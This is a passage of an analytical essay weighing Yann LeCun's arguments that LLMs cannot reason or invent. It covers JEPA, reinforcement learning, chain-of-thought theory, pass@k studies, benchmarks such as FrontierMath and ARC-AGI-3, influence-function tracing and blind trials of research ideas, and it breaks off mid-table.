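LeCun told Fridman that he and his colleagues had tried for about ten years to train models on video as one would on text, by having them predict what comes next, and that it had been "a complete failure". This approach is the obvious next step if video contains what text leaves out.

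LeCun attributes the difficulty of predicting images, compared with text, to the number of possible outcomes. An LLM chooses among about 100,000 tokens, so it can give each one a probability. The number of possible small colour images, at 224 by 224 pixels with 256 levels for each of three colours, has more than 360,000 digits, so no network can list a probability for each. A network that has to produce one picture tends to produce a blurry average of the likely ones. Most of the detail is also unpredictable. When a camera pans across a room, the first frames may suggest that a wall is coming, but they contain no information about the painting on it.

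Kantrowitz objected that video generators had become quite good at depicting people, with legs that now bent at the joints. LeCun said that this came from training on enormous numbers of videos of people, and that spilled wine in generated videos still floated in the air. Modern generators don't have to list every possible image, because they start with visual noise and remove it step by step. LeCun's case against them is therefore now that drawing every droplet is a poor way to learn that water spills, rather than that they cannot make convincing pictures.

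His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Engineers hide part of a video clip. An encoder, a neural network that turns a clip into a list of numbers called a representation, processes the incomplete clip, while a second encoder, usually identical, processes the full one. Another network, the predictor, then tries to work out the full clip's representation from the incomplete clip's. If x is the incomplete clip and y the full one, training reduces

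D(Enc(y), Pred(Enc(x))),

where Enc is the encoder, Pred is the predictor and D is a measure of the distance between two representations. Since the system never has to redraw the clip, the encoder can drop whatever is unpredictable. It can represent the fact that a pen balanced on its tip will fall without representing the direction.

But the encoders can also drop everything. If they output the same numbers for every clip, the predictor is always right and the system has learned nothing, which LeCun calls collapse. Engineers can prevent it by training the encoders to give different inputs different representations, but according to LeCun's slides, this works only for fairly short representations of around 200 numbers. Engineers can also make one encoder a slowly updated copy of the other, which is fast, though he admits that "we don't completely understand why it works". The method he covers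 at most length trains the encoders to produce representations that contain a lot of information about the input. But mathematicians can calculate only an upper limit on that information, so a high score does not guarantee that the representations contain much of it.

JEPA has had some success. LeCun said on the podcast that when his team showed a video version of JEPA an impossible event, such as a ball vanishing behind a screen, its prediction error "goes through the roof". Xie and Alanwar report that visual representations learned without language now match those learned with captions. A JEPA that also takes an action as input can serve as a world model. These results don't show that a JEPA can do science or even hold a conversation.

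*Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan et al., 2026), a study LeCun helped supervise, suggests that learning from video may not require a new design. Tong, Fan and colleagues trained networks from scratch on text, images and video together, to predict the next token of text, as an LLM does, and to remove noise from images, as an image generator does. The method borrows some of LeCun's thinking, though it is not JEPA, because the networks mostly worked with representations from an existing image encoder instead of raw pixels. Networks that used raw pixels generated worse images but answered questions about images nearly as well.

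Tong and colleagues trained some networks on 520 billion tokens of text and others on the same text plus 520 billion tokens of visual data. The visual data made little difference to how well the networks predicted text. Plain video slightly improved prediction of text similar to the training data and slightly worsened prediction of less familiar text. In a separate test, networks had to predict what a robot's camera would show after a given movement. Networks trained on a total of 200 billion tokens were already competitive when only 1% of those tokens came from robot navigation. They had learned most of this skill from general data, and ordinary video helped the most.

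These networks were small, with about 2.3 billion parameters in the standard version, but they acquired a simple world model without giving up next-token prediction. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to build world models by extending LLMs. The results are less encouraging for the idea that video will make models more intelligent in general, since adding video barely improved their predictions of text.

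Learning from video also takes a lot of data. Tong and colleagues estimated that, as the amount of computing C grows, the ideal amounts of visual data and text grow as C^0.63 and C^0.53, respectively. Going from 1 billion parameters to 1 trillion would therefore increase the visual data needed by a factor 51 times as large as the increase for text. A design that uses only some of its parameters for each token halved the gap between the two exponents.

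### Is the text running out?

LeCun's claim in March 2025 that developers had "kind of run out of natural text data" was premature. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, ten times what LeCun's typical LLM learns from, and that developers would use it up sometime between 2026 and 2032. Even the whole stock is only about 9 × 10¹⁴ bytes, as much data as eight four-year-olds have seen.

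The early end of that range has now arrived, and AI progress has not stalled. Amodei says it sped up in 2026. Developers have found other things to train on, including synthetic data (text that models write themselves) and answers they pay experts to write. LeCun expected little from either. On the podcast he said that the costs were ballooning and "the returns are not that great". He told Manyika that there is no end to the questions people might ask, so a model that seems brilliant can look stupid when someone words a question in a way its trainers did not foresee. By December 2025 he was also dismissing "new tweaks on RL" (reinforcement learning), as quoted in The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025).

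LeCun may still be right that text alone is not enough, but many models now also learn from images and sound, usually by converting them into tokens for a language model to process. In 2024 he called these additions "basically hacks", and there is some evidence for that view. Xie and Alanwar gave six models pictures and text that conflicted. The models relied more on whichever source was more reliable, but they adjusted only 11% to 82% as much as they ideally should have, and many answers simply copied the text.

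Reinforcement learning has changed the supply problem more, at least in some fields. When a model practises on mathematical problems and a program such as Lean checks its proofs, the proofs that pass are new data that no person had to write. LeCun acknowledged this in his conversation with Manyika, saying that a system can rate its own output when it writes programs or proofs, because a computer can run or check them.

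This also weakens his claim that LLMs have no contact with reality. He told Fridman that intelligence must be grounded in some reality, but said a simulated one would do. A computer that runs a model's program and returns an error message is a very narrow reality, but it responds to what the model does, and its responses don't depend on what anyone has written. Cell cultures and clinical trials respond too, but they can take weeks or years, and a model cannot run thousands of them overnight.

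## Theory: whether an LLM can reason to something new

LeCun also argues that LLMs can't really reason because of the way they produce answers. This argument would hold even if text contained everything a scientist needs to know.

### One token at a time

An LLM passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024, LeCun pointed out that the computation behind an answer is therefore proportional to the size of the network times the number of tokens. A network with 70 billion parameters does about 140 billion additions and multiplications per token, whether it is naming a capital city, stating that a theorem is true, or responding to a question that no computer can answer. LeCun called the reasoning in LLMs "very, very primitive" because the computation per token stays constant, whereas people spend longer on harder problems.

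In Shaastra's *The future of AI is not LLMs* (2024), he connected this to the older idea of reasoning as search, which most AI researchers held before neural networks took over. A program that finds the shortest route between two cities compares possible routes, and a chess program explores the tree of moves and replies. This tree grows exponentially, so the program has to skip nearly all lines of play. With 30 legal moves each turn, there are 729 million possible sequences of six moves, but only 729 if the program follows just the three most promising moves each turn.

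LeCun said on the Big Technology Podcast that engineers have to add search to an LLM from outside, and that the system then has to write out every candidate before anything judges it. He wants the search to happen before there is any text. In the design he described to Fridman, a neural network takes a question x and a candidate thought z, which is a list of numbers instead of a sentence. It outputs a number E(x, z), called the energy, which is zero if z answers x well and large if it doesn't. The computer looks for the z with the lowest energy, and a simple LLM then puts that z into words. Because the numbers in z can change by tiny amounts, the computer can work out which small change would lower the energy most, and it can repeat this step for as long as the problem requires.

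LeCun bases this partly on how people think. He speaks French and English, and he told Fridman that he thinks about a mathematical concept in much the same way in either language, though he made an exception for puns. This is reasonable evidence about people, but machines don't have to reason as people do. LeCun reminded Manyika that a $30 gadget can beat most of us at chess. The gadget uses a search that nobody could carry out in their head.

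鉅亨網's *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM*, an article on a Taiwanese financial news site, has a better example of what LeCun thinks is missing. When a user asks whether to walk to a car wash 100 metres away, many LLMs recommend walking because it is close, even though the car has to get there too. LeCun thinks a model that writes out its working compares which text sounds more like a good plan, without simulating what would happen if someone followed it.

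LeCun told Fridman that many systems able to plan their answers would appear over the next few years, but with a blueprint "extremely different" from that of LLMs. OpenAI introduced o1 six months later. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival, R1, and explained that it was an ordinary LLM, still writing one token at a time, with a lot of added reinforcement learning. LeCun was right that developers would try to build systems that think before they answer, but wrong about how they would do it, unless one agrees with him that these systems don't really reason.

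### Do errors pile up?

In 2024 LeCun also had a mathematical argument that long answers are bound to go wrong. He told Fridman that every token has some chance of taking the answer outside the set of reasonable ones. If e is that chance, and it is independent from one token to the next, the probability that an answer of n tokens is right is

(1 − e)^n.

With one error per thousand tokens (e = 0.001), an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct about 37% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens only 0.005% of the time. Reasoning models often write more than 10,000 tokens, so they would be nearly useless if this calculation were accurate.

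The result is very different if a checker repairs 99% of the errors. Then e falls to 0.00001, and an answer of 10,000 tokens is right about 90% of the time. The probability still declines exponentially, reaching 0.005% at a million tokens, but answers can be a hundred times as long with the same chance of being right.

LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption", and it is clearly false. Most tokens in a proof finish a word or copy a symbol, and the risk of error comes mainly at a few hard steps. Errors can also cluster, because a model that misreads the question may get everything after that wrong. If ten answers of 10,000 tokens each contain 100 errors in total, the rate is one error per thousand tokens, as before, but all 100 could be in one answer and the other nine could have none.

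The formula also assumes that a model can never recover from a mistake. Suppose instead that, after a mistake, the model has a probability r of getting back on track at each later token. In a long answer, it will then be on track for about r/(r + e) of its tokens. With e = 0.001 and r = 0.01, that is 91%, and it does not keep falling as the answer gets longer.

Finally, the formula assumes that a model can't recover once it leaves a correct line of reasoning. LeCun did allow for a set of reasonable answers, but a mathematician can usually prove a theorem in several ways and can abandon a false start without harming the proof.

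Fridman asked whether a model might be pulled back toward the truth because truth is common in the training data. LeCun said no, giving his usual reason that developers cannot train a model for every possible question. He added that translating a few words of a question into another language can be enough to make the model produce nonsense. His argument concerns unfamiliar questions, though, and has little to do with the length of the answer.

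The formula describes current systems very badly. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found with Claude is about 17 million lines of Lean code, and that Lean's checker accepted it. If each line had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of containing an uncorrected error, the probability that every line was correct would have more than 7,000 zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit.

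### What written-out working adds

LeCun's point about fixed computation is more serious, and complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for different kinds of computer, offers a precise version of it. One example is tracking a ball under one of five cups through a list of a thousand swaps. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all LLMs, has a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only the results of earlier layers. If it has to output the final position immediately, it will fail once the list is long enough, assuming a standard conjecture in the field. But if it can write down the ball's position after each swap, it has to work out only one swap at a time. Each token it writes becomes part of its input, so the written working acts as a memory and gives the network as many extra steps as it needs.

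Merrill and Sabharwal proved general results of this kind in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). If the working grows in proportion to the length of the question, a slightly idealised transformer can follow any process with a fixed number of states, such as the positions of the ball. If the working can grow as some power of the length, such as its square or cube, the transformer can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that also grows as some power of the length. Li, Liu and colleagues proved similar results in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024). They also trained small transformers on tasks like the one with the cups, and found that written working made them much more accurate, especially if they had few layers.

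A search procedure is a computer program, so a transformer can in principle carry one out by writing down a candidate, testing it, and trying another if it fails. The lack of a built-in search mechanism is therefore not a mathematical barrier for an LLM that can write at unlimited length. But Merrill and Sabharwal proved only that suitable parameters exist, and training might never produce them.

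Written working may also be a wasteful way to search. In an interview with Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, LeCun called it "a very, very inefficient way" of getting LLMs to approach reasoning. He could well be right, since people don't seem to need thousands of words to plan a table. But calling the method inefficient is a much weaker objection than saying that LLMs cannot invent.

### Training a model to check its own work

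Developers look for suitable parameters mainly through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. In a common version, called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and a program gives each a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The software then calculates how much better or worse each answer did than the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

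If two answers out of eight are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right answers more probable and those in the wrong answers less probable.

The program checks only the result, so nobody has to show the model how to reason. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, describes reasoning habits as arising from this training without any outside program that makes the model reflect. The best-known example is DeepSeek's R1, which began to re-examine its own working though nobody had taught it to, an "aha moment" cited in *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A model that tries an approach, finds a contradiction and goes back is searching in LeCun's sense, though in words. It can still do this after training, without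 the program that checked its answers.

Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, defended LLMs in a public debate with LeCun. According to The Decoder's *The case against predicting tokens to build AGI*, he compared next-token prediction to natural selection, a simple rule that produced very complex things. He also said models could already solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that were not in their training data. LeCun's case was mainly about the physical world.

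He has since made an exception for mathematics and programming. LLMs work well there, he told Gamble, because "the mere manipulation of symbols is actually kind of the substrate of reasoning". He described these as narrow cases, but the concession seriously weakens his claim that LLMs cannot invent, because mathematicians and programmers invent things all the time. If an LLM can reason in their fields, the search argument can rule out invention only in fields where scientists must predict how physical things behave.

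### New abilities, or old ones made reliable?

Some of the best evidence for LeCun's side came a month after his interview. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) examines whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it better at ones it could already solve. It compares models before and after the training using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of a model's k attempts is right.

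A model's measured success depends heavily on how many attempts it gets. If it has a 2% chance of solving a problem, its pass@1 is 2%, but its chance of succeeding at least once in 128 independent attempts (pass@128) is 1 − 0.98^128, or about 92%. Training that raises the 2% to 60% makes the model far more useful but hardly changes its pass@128. If training extends what the model can do, pass@k should rise at large k too.

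Yue and colleagues tested models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on six sets of mathematical problems, and ran further tests on programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models (those without reinforcement learning) overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On the Minerva problem set, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, an American contest for strong high-school students, trained models that started almost 30 points ahead also lost their lead as the number of attempts grew. The training had made some correct solutions more likely and others so unlikely that they stopped appearing.

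Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The base model used sound reasoning at least once on 24 of the 25 problems it solved, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. In programming, where a guess would have to pass a series of tests, the base models again overtook the trained ones. The base models also gave high probability to the trained models' solutions, which suggests that training brought out reasoning the base models already had.

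These results support LeCun's view that reinforcement learning adds less than it appears to. They are harder to reconcile with his view that LLMs mostly retrieve, because they also suggest that a model trained mainly to predict text can work out solutions to hard problems, if only once in a hundred tries. He could reply that the base models remembered the solutions, which is possible for some problems because AIME 2024 took place several months before the Qwen2.5 models came out.

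The distinction between creating an ability and bringing out an existing one also becomes less clear as problems get longer. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps and a base model gets each one right half the time. It will find the whole proof about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success at each step to 95%, it will find the proof 36% of the time. The training has only made steps the model could already take more probable, but the model can now prove something it would almost never have proved before. Yue and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with their measure, since even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution. They point out that their base models needed only a realistic number of attempts, but a research problem may need far more.

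*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains why ordinary training has trouble with hard problems. If every answer in a group is wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, all the answers in a group of 16 will be wrong about 98% of the time. Yue and colleagues note that reinforcement learning did discover new strategies in games such as Go. But when a program plays Go against itself, one side wins, so it always has a success to learn from.

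Cai and colleagues tried to overcome this with five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem to find those it rarely or never solved. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 of these problems, trained the model on solutions written by a stronger model, and then used ordinary reinforcement learning on a larger set. On AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and another set of contest problems, this method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models. Ordinary reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points, consistent with Yue and colleagues' finding.

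Training can extend what a model is able to solve, but in this case only with help from a better model. The developer of the world's best model has no better one to copy. It could pay experts for solutions, or run enough attempts that a few succeed and can be reinforced in training. Cai and colleagues also cite researchers who made problems easier by starting the model partway through a solution, and others who found that longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning extended a model's abilities without a teacher. The models in both experiments were small by 2026 standards, so neither result is strong evidence of how far the largest ones can go.

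Results from much larger systems make the dispute matter less to LeCun's case. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had solved at least 372 long-standing problems by October 2026. If the underlying model had already gained that ability by learning to predict text, LeCun was wrong about what such training can teach. If reinforcement learning created the ability, he was wrong that the reasoning added to an LLM isn't real reasoning. His best remaining defence is that OpenAI's system was not really an LLM.

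### What counts as an LLM

LeCun had prepared this defence by telling Manyika that "there's no search in a pure LLM" and that systems in which an LLM produces many candidates and another network picks the best are "no longer pure LLMs". On the Big Technology Podcast, he compared the LLM in a future thinking machine to Broca's area, a small part of the brain involved in producing speech.

LeCun's claim is plausible if an LLM is only a network that predicts text and answers without working through intermediate steps, and the results about the cups partly support it. But by March 2025 OpenAI had been selling a reasoning model for six months, so under that definition LeCun would have been warning investors about a method that the leading companies had already moved beyond.

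A reasoning model is harder to classify. It usually has the same kind of network as its base model and can run without any other program, so it differs only in its training. LeCun seems to count it as an LLM, since he told Kantrowitz that developers were trying to add reasoning by "modifying the current paradigm without completely changing it". If so, his claim covers products that people use, and one original proof by such a model working alone would refute it.

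Some systems combine an LLM with a search procedure and a checker such as Lean. If these systems count as LLMs, the new results in mathematics have already refuted LeCun. He could defend his claim by saying they don't, but then we could no longer use it to judge whether a country of geniuses is coming, since Amodei's definition does not require a pure LLM. LeCun did not use this defence in the post NDTV quotes about the Riemann proof.

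鉅亨網 reports that LeCun considers tools and reflection loops to be outside additions that don't change how a model learns. That is true of a model that merely calls a calculator, but not of one trained on the proofs that a checker accepts, because training changes its parameters and it may later find similar proofs without the checker. In the same article, he predicts that by early 2027 everyone will see the need for a new paradigm. If a reasoning model with a checker is no longer an LLM, the leading companies have arguably adopted a new paradigm already, though not the one he had in mind.

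It may be more useful to ask which part of a combined system does the inventing. Lean checks proofs but does not propose them. If an LLM had to produce a billion nearly random candidates for each success, the success would come mostly from the checker and the amount of computing, as in LeCun's comparison with writing programs at random, whereas if it needed ten, the success would come mostly from the LLM. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI's agents used, on average, about as much computing power per solution as three hours of reasoning by the company's public models. That is far too little for a nearly random search through possible proofs.

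But OpenAI has not released enough information to settle the matter. Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of LLMs, complains in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that the company did not describe the system's architecture or say how often it failed. He also wants to know whether the model wrote each proof in full before Lean checked it, or revised it using Lean's feedback. OpenAI has published its agents' reasoning for only ten of the 372 problems.

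## Controlled tests: retrieved answers or worked-out ones

Controlled tests avoid some of this secrecy because the people who run them choose the questions and the working conditions. To tell remembered answers from worked-out ones, researchers have set exams whose answers are hard to look up, altered familiar problems to see whether models can still solve them, traced models' answers back to the training data, and asked experts to rate research ideas without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them.

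### Exams with answers that are hard to look up

GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be "Google-proof". According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the right field got 65% right. Highly skilled people from other fields got only 34%, though they could search the whole web and spent more than half an hour on average. Guessing would have given them 25%. When the test came out, GPT-4 scored 39% on the hardest 198 questions. OpenAI's comparison of o1 with PhD students, in September 2024, was based on questions of this kind.

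A question that outsiders can't answer even with a search engine may be easy for anyone who remembers the right chapter of a graduate textbook. An LLM has in effect read all the textbooks, so a high score on GPQA is compatible with LeCun's view of an LLM as a gigantic memory.

The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI designed Humanity's Last Exam to be much harder. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics, competed for $500,000 in prizes by submitting original questions with short, checkable answers (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). The organisers tested each question on several leading models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. About 13,000 questions stumped the models, and expert reviewers narrowed these down to 2,500. This filtering partly explains the low early scores, such as 2.7% for GPT-4o and 8% for o1. For every model tested, the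 typical gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy was more than 70 percentage points.

*Watson & Holmes* (2026) reports a top score of about 38% in early 2026. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools. The tools matter because a model with a browser can search for questions that have been public since early 2025. Which questions a model gets right also matters. One sample question is how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports, which a person either knows or looks up. Another defines a random process on a network, and the task is to work out for which kinds of network the process ends up favouring no outcome over any other, which takes something close to a proof.

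FrontierMath is a mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI built in late 2024 with more than 70 mathematicians, who wrote hundreds of new problems in fields such as number theory and algebraic geometry. By September 2025 no model had reached 25%, though GPT-5 came close, according to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026). Eight months later, *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reported that a system of agents had solved 23 of 48 problems in the hardest tier. Epoch AI had described these problems as short research projects and said AI might not solve some of them for decades. The writer Benjamin Todd, reviewing old AI forecasts in October 2026, put the best FrontierMath score at 94% by September.

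All these exams are vulnerable to contamination, in which the questions, or close copies of them, get into a model's training data. Reworded copies can raise scores too, and simple searches for matching text miss them. Epoch AI keeps most FrontierMath problems secret, but *Thinking Machines* (2025) reports that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to nearly all of its problems and solutions, except for 50 that Epoch AI held back. OpenAI had agreed, though only verbally, not to train on the material it could access.

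It is possible to estimate how much contamination the scores would require. If a model has memorised a share c of the answers and can work out a share a of the rest, its score is

c + (1 − c)a.

If the models' real ability on FrontierMath had stayed at 25% since September 2025, a model would need to have memorised 92% of the answers to score 94%. Leakage might explain some of the rise, but it is unlikely to explain nearly all of it. Leakage also fits badly with the AI co-mathematician's result, because Epoch AI entered the problems itself and kept them from the system's developers.

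Contests avoid contamination more simply, because their problems are new on the day. AFP reported in July 2026 that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had announced perfect scores for their AI systems on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students. According to NDTV, seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores. The systems probably used techniques familiar from older contests, as the students did, but they could not have stored the solutions. LeCun's description of LLMs as "not good" at solving new problems is out of date, at least for problems of this kind.

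Even a perfect exam score does not show that a model can do the work of a PhD student. Wolf pointed out that exam questions have known answers, whereas a PhD student may spend months on a question without knowing whether it has an answer or whether anyone will care. Phan and colleagues warned in advance that a high score on their exam "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities".

### Altered problems and unfamiliar games

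If a model has only memorised a problem and its solution, a small change to the problem should lead it to a wrong answer. Researchers at Apple tested this in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) by turning 100 school word problems into templates and varying the names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions, though the strongest barely changed. Adding an irrelevant remark lowered scores much more, by up to 65%. When a problem about a boy picking kiwis mentioned that five of them were a bit smaller than average, some models subtracted those five from the total.

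The kiwi error looks like a model following the usual pattern of word problems without understanding the story. But that pattern is sensible, because school problems rarely include useless numbers. The researchers also did not check how many people would make the same mistake.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), also from Apple, tested reasoning models on puzzles that researchers could make gradually harder. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a stopover and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks take 31 moves and 15 take 32,767. The models solved the small versions but failed completely beyond a certain size, even when the researchers gave them the method. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also began to write out less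 reasoning, though they had room for more.

Critics correctly pointed out that some versions of another puzzle, about crossing a river, had no solution, so the researchers had marked models wrong for failing to solve them. Critics also objected that models had to list every move, which for the tallest stacks would not fit in the space allowed. This objection was weaker, because models were already failing at around 10 disks, where the list of 1,023 moves would have fitted. A better defence of the models is that few people could write out that many moves without a mistake, and many of the models could write a short program that would. Understanding a long procedure is a different skill from carrying it out by hand, and an agent that can run its own program only needs to understand it.

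Both Apple studies used models that are now old and puzzles that appear all over the internet. The researcher François Chollet's ARC-AGI tests instead use visual puzzles designed to be unlike anything a model was trained on. The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes 135 simple games that come without instructions or a stated goal. A player has to find out what the controls do, guess the aim and plan how to reach it. People with no preparation solved all 135 games, while four leading models each scored below 1%.

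The score measures efficiency as well as success. For each level it is

(human actions / AI actions)²,

up to a maximum of 1, where the human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that needs twice as many actions therefore gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. The designers also planned to stop a model after five times the human count, which would give any completed level at least 4%. Scores below 1% therefore mean that the models failed almost everything except perhaps a few early levels.

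Scores then rose very quickly:

| 2026 | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the best of the four | 0.37% |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol, keeping its reasoning between moves | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra, with a special set-up | 100% |

Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, was struck that GPT-5.6 scored only 7.8% on a test where people reliably score above 90%, despite its success with research mathematics. The score was low partly because the official test software discarded the model's reasoning after every move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a test in which the company kept the reasoning and had the model summarise older material instead of losing it. GPT-5.6 Sol then completed all six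 levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. Forgetting had lowered its overall score by about 30 percentage points, which is a strange failure for a system supposed to have a gigantic memory and little else.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted general settings of this sort as long as developers had not made them for the test. He ruled out software with built-in knowledge of the games. One result supports that rule. With a purpose-built program around it, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the programmers knew and 0% on one they did not. The December result needs similar caution, because Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% only with an adapter from its provider. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the earlier Astra a score of 62.7% with the standard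 set-up, which lets a model carry forward notes it has chosen to keep. If the earlier Astra was equally efficient on every level, it needed about 26% more actions than a very good human beginner.

Developers may have trained their models on similar games once the format was public. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the test's technical report, reports that such training had made earlier versions less informative. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a check on this using Witness, a private set of puzzle games. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much less there than on ARC-AGI-3. When a game used common mechanics, Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules before its first move, but when a game combined rules in an unusual way, it did worse than the older model. Guanghan Ning, who made Witness, thinks training on the genre would produce this pattern.

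Practising on similar games doesn't mean a model retrieved its answers, since people also get better at puzzle games by playing them. The games in the test were still new, and the model had to work out their rules. But LeCun's standard for human-level intelligence was coping with a new situation after little or no training, and a model that has practised on thousands of similar games does not clearly meet it.

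### Tracing answers to the training data

The best way to find out whether a model is remembering would be to look at what it learned the answer from. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, came close to doing this. Ideally, they would have deleted one training document, trained the model again and checked whether its answer became less likely. Nobody can afford to do that millions of times, so they estimated the effect with a formula from statistics:

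influence of document x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ).

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and L is the error that training tries to reduce. ∇L(x, θ) shows how training on document x changes the parameters, and ∇f(θ) shows which changes would make the answer more probable. H describes how the error curves as the parameters change, which determines how far training on a document moves them. H is too large to calculate exactly for a model with billions of parameters, so Ruis and colleagues approximated it. They checked their method on a smaller set of training examples and found that removing the most influential examples and retraining lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

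They applied the method to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and to a sample of 5 million training documents. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as how high the tallest mountain is, and 40 simple math questions, such as what (7 − 4) × 7 equals or what the slope of a line between two points is.

The answers to 55% of the factual questions appeared among the 500 most influential documents for the smaller model, and 30% for the larger one. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. A search found steps of the solution elsewhere in the sample for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, so the answers weren't simply missing from it. The influential documents for the mathematical questions mostly showed how to do that type of problem. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 included code or mathematics explaining how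 to calculate a slope, and a document that helped with one slope question tended to help with the others.

This is direct evidence against the idea that LLMs only look up stored answers, but it comes from a narrow test. Ruis and colleagues searched a small part of the training data, so they might have missed rare documents that contained the full answers, though they think this is unlikely for such simple arithmetic. They also ignored the later training that turned the models into assistants, and tested only problem types that the models got right at least 80% of the time. Nobody has shown that frontier models produce research proofs in the same way.

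The models had learned a general method and applied it to new numbers, so they were not inventing anything either. This is much like LeCun's colleague who remembers the old textbook with solutions to similar equations. LeCun would presumably call that memory, but remembering a method is much more powerful than remembering answers, because one method can solve countless problems that nobody has written down.

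*LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that when an LLM seems to discover something in a theoretical field, it is often repeating published work without citing it. The paper cites research showing that models reproduce passages of training text, and suggests that they do the same with ideas. The suspicion is reasonable, but copying an idea is different from copying a passage, and it takes an expert to spot.

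### Blind trials of research ideas

LeCun said LLMs were even worse at finding problems than at solving them. Asking a model for research ideas comes closer to testing this than an exam does. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, ran a large blind trial six months before LeCun's interview. They paid 49 researchers in language and AI to write one idea each, on topics such as making LLMs more truthful. On each topic, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read related papers, produced 4,000 rough ideas and ranked the best ones. A program rewrote all the proposals in the same style, and 79 reviewers scored them from 1 to 10.

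Reviewers rated the AI's ideas 5.64 for novelty on average and the researchers' ideas 4.84, a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations that is very unlikely to be due to chance. They rated the AI's ideas slightly lower on feasibility, 6.34 against 6.61, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The comparison favoured the AI in one important way, because its entries came from heavy sampling while each person contributed a single idea, as *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) notes. Of the 49 researchers, 37 had thought of theirs on the spot, and on average they placed it in about the top 43% of their past ideas. The AI was less productive than its output suggests, since only about 200 of every 4,000 ideas were distinct. Novelty ratings are also unreliable. When Si and colleagues split the reviewers into two groups, the groups agreed on which ideas were good or bad only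 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The same team then had people carry out the ideas to see whether they worked. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each on the experiments and wrote a short paper. New reviewers scored the projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

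| Average score (1–10) | Human idea, before | AI idea, before | Human idea, after | AI idea, after |
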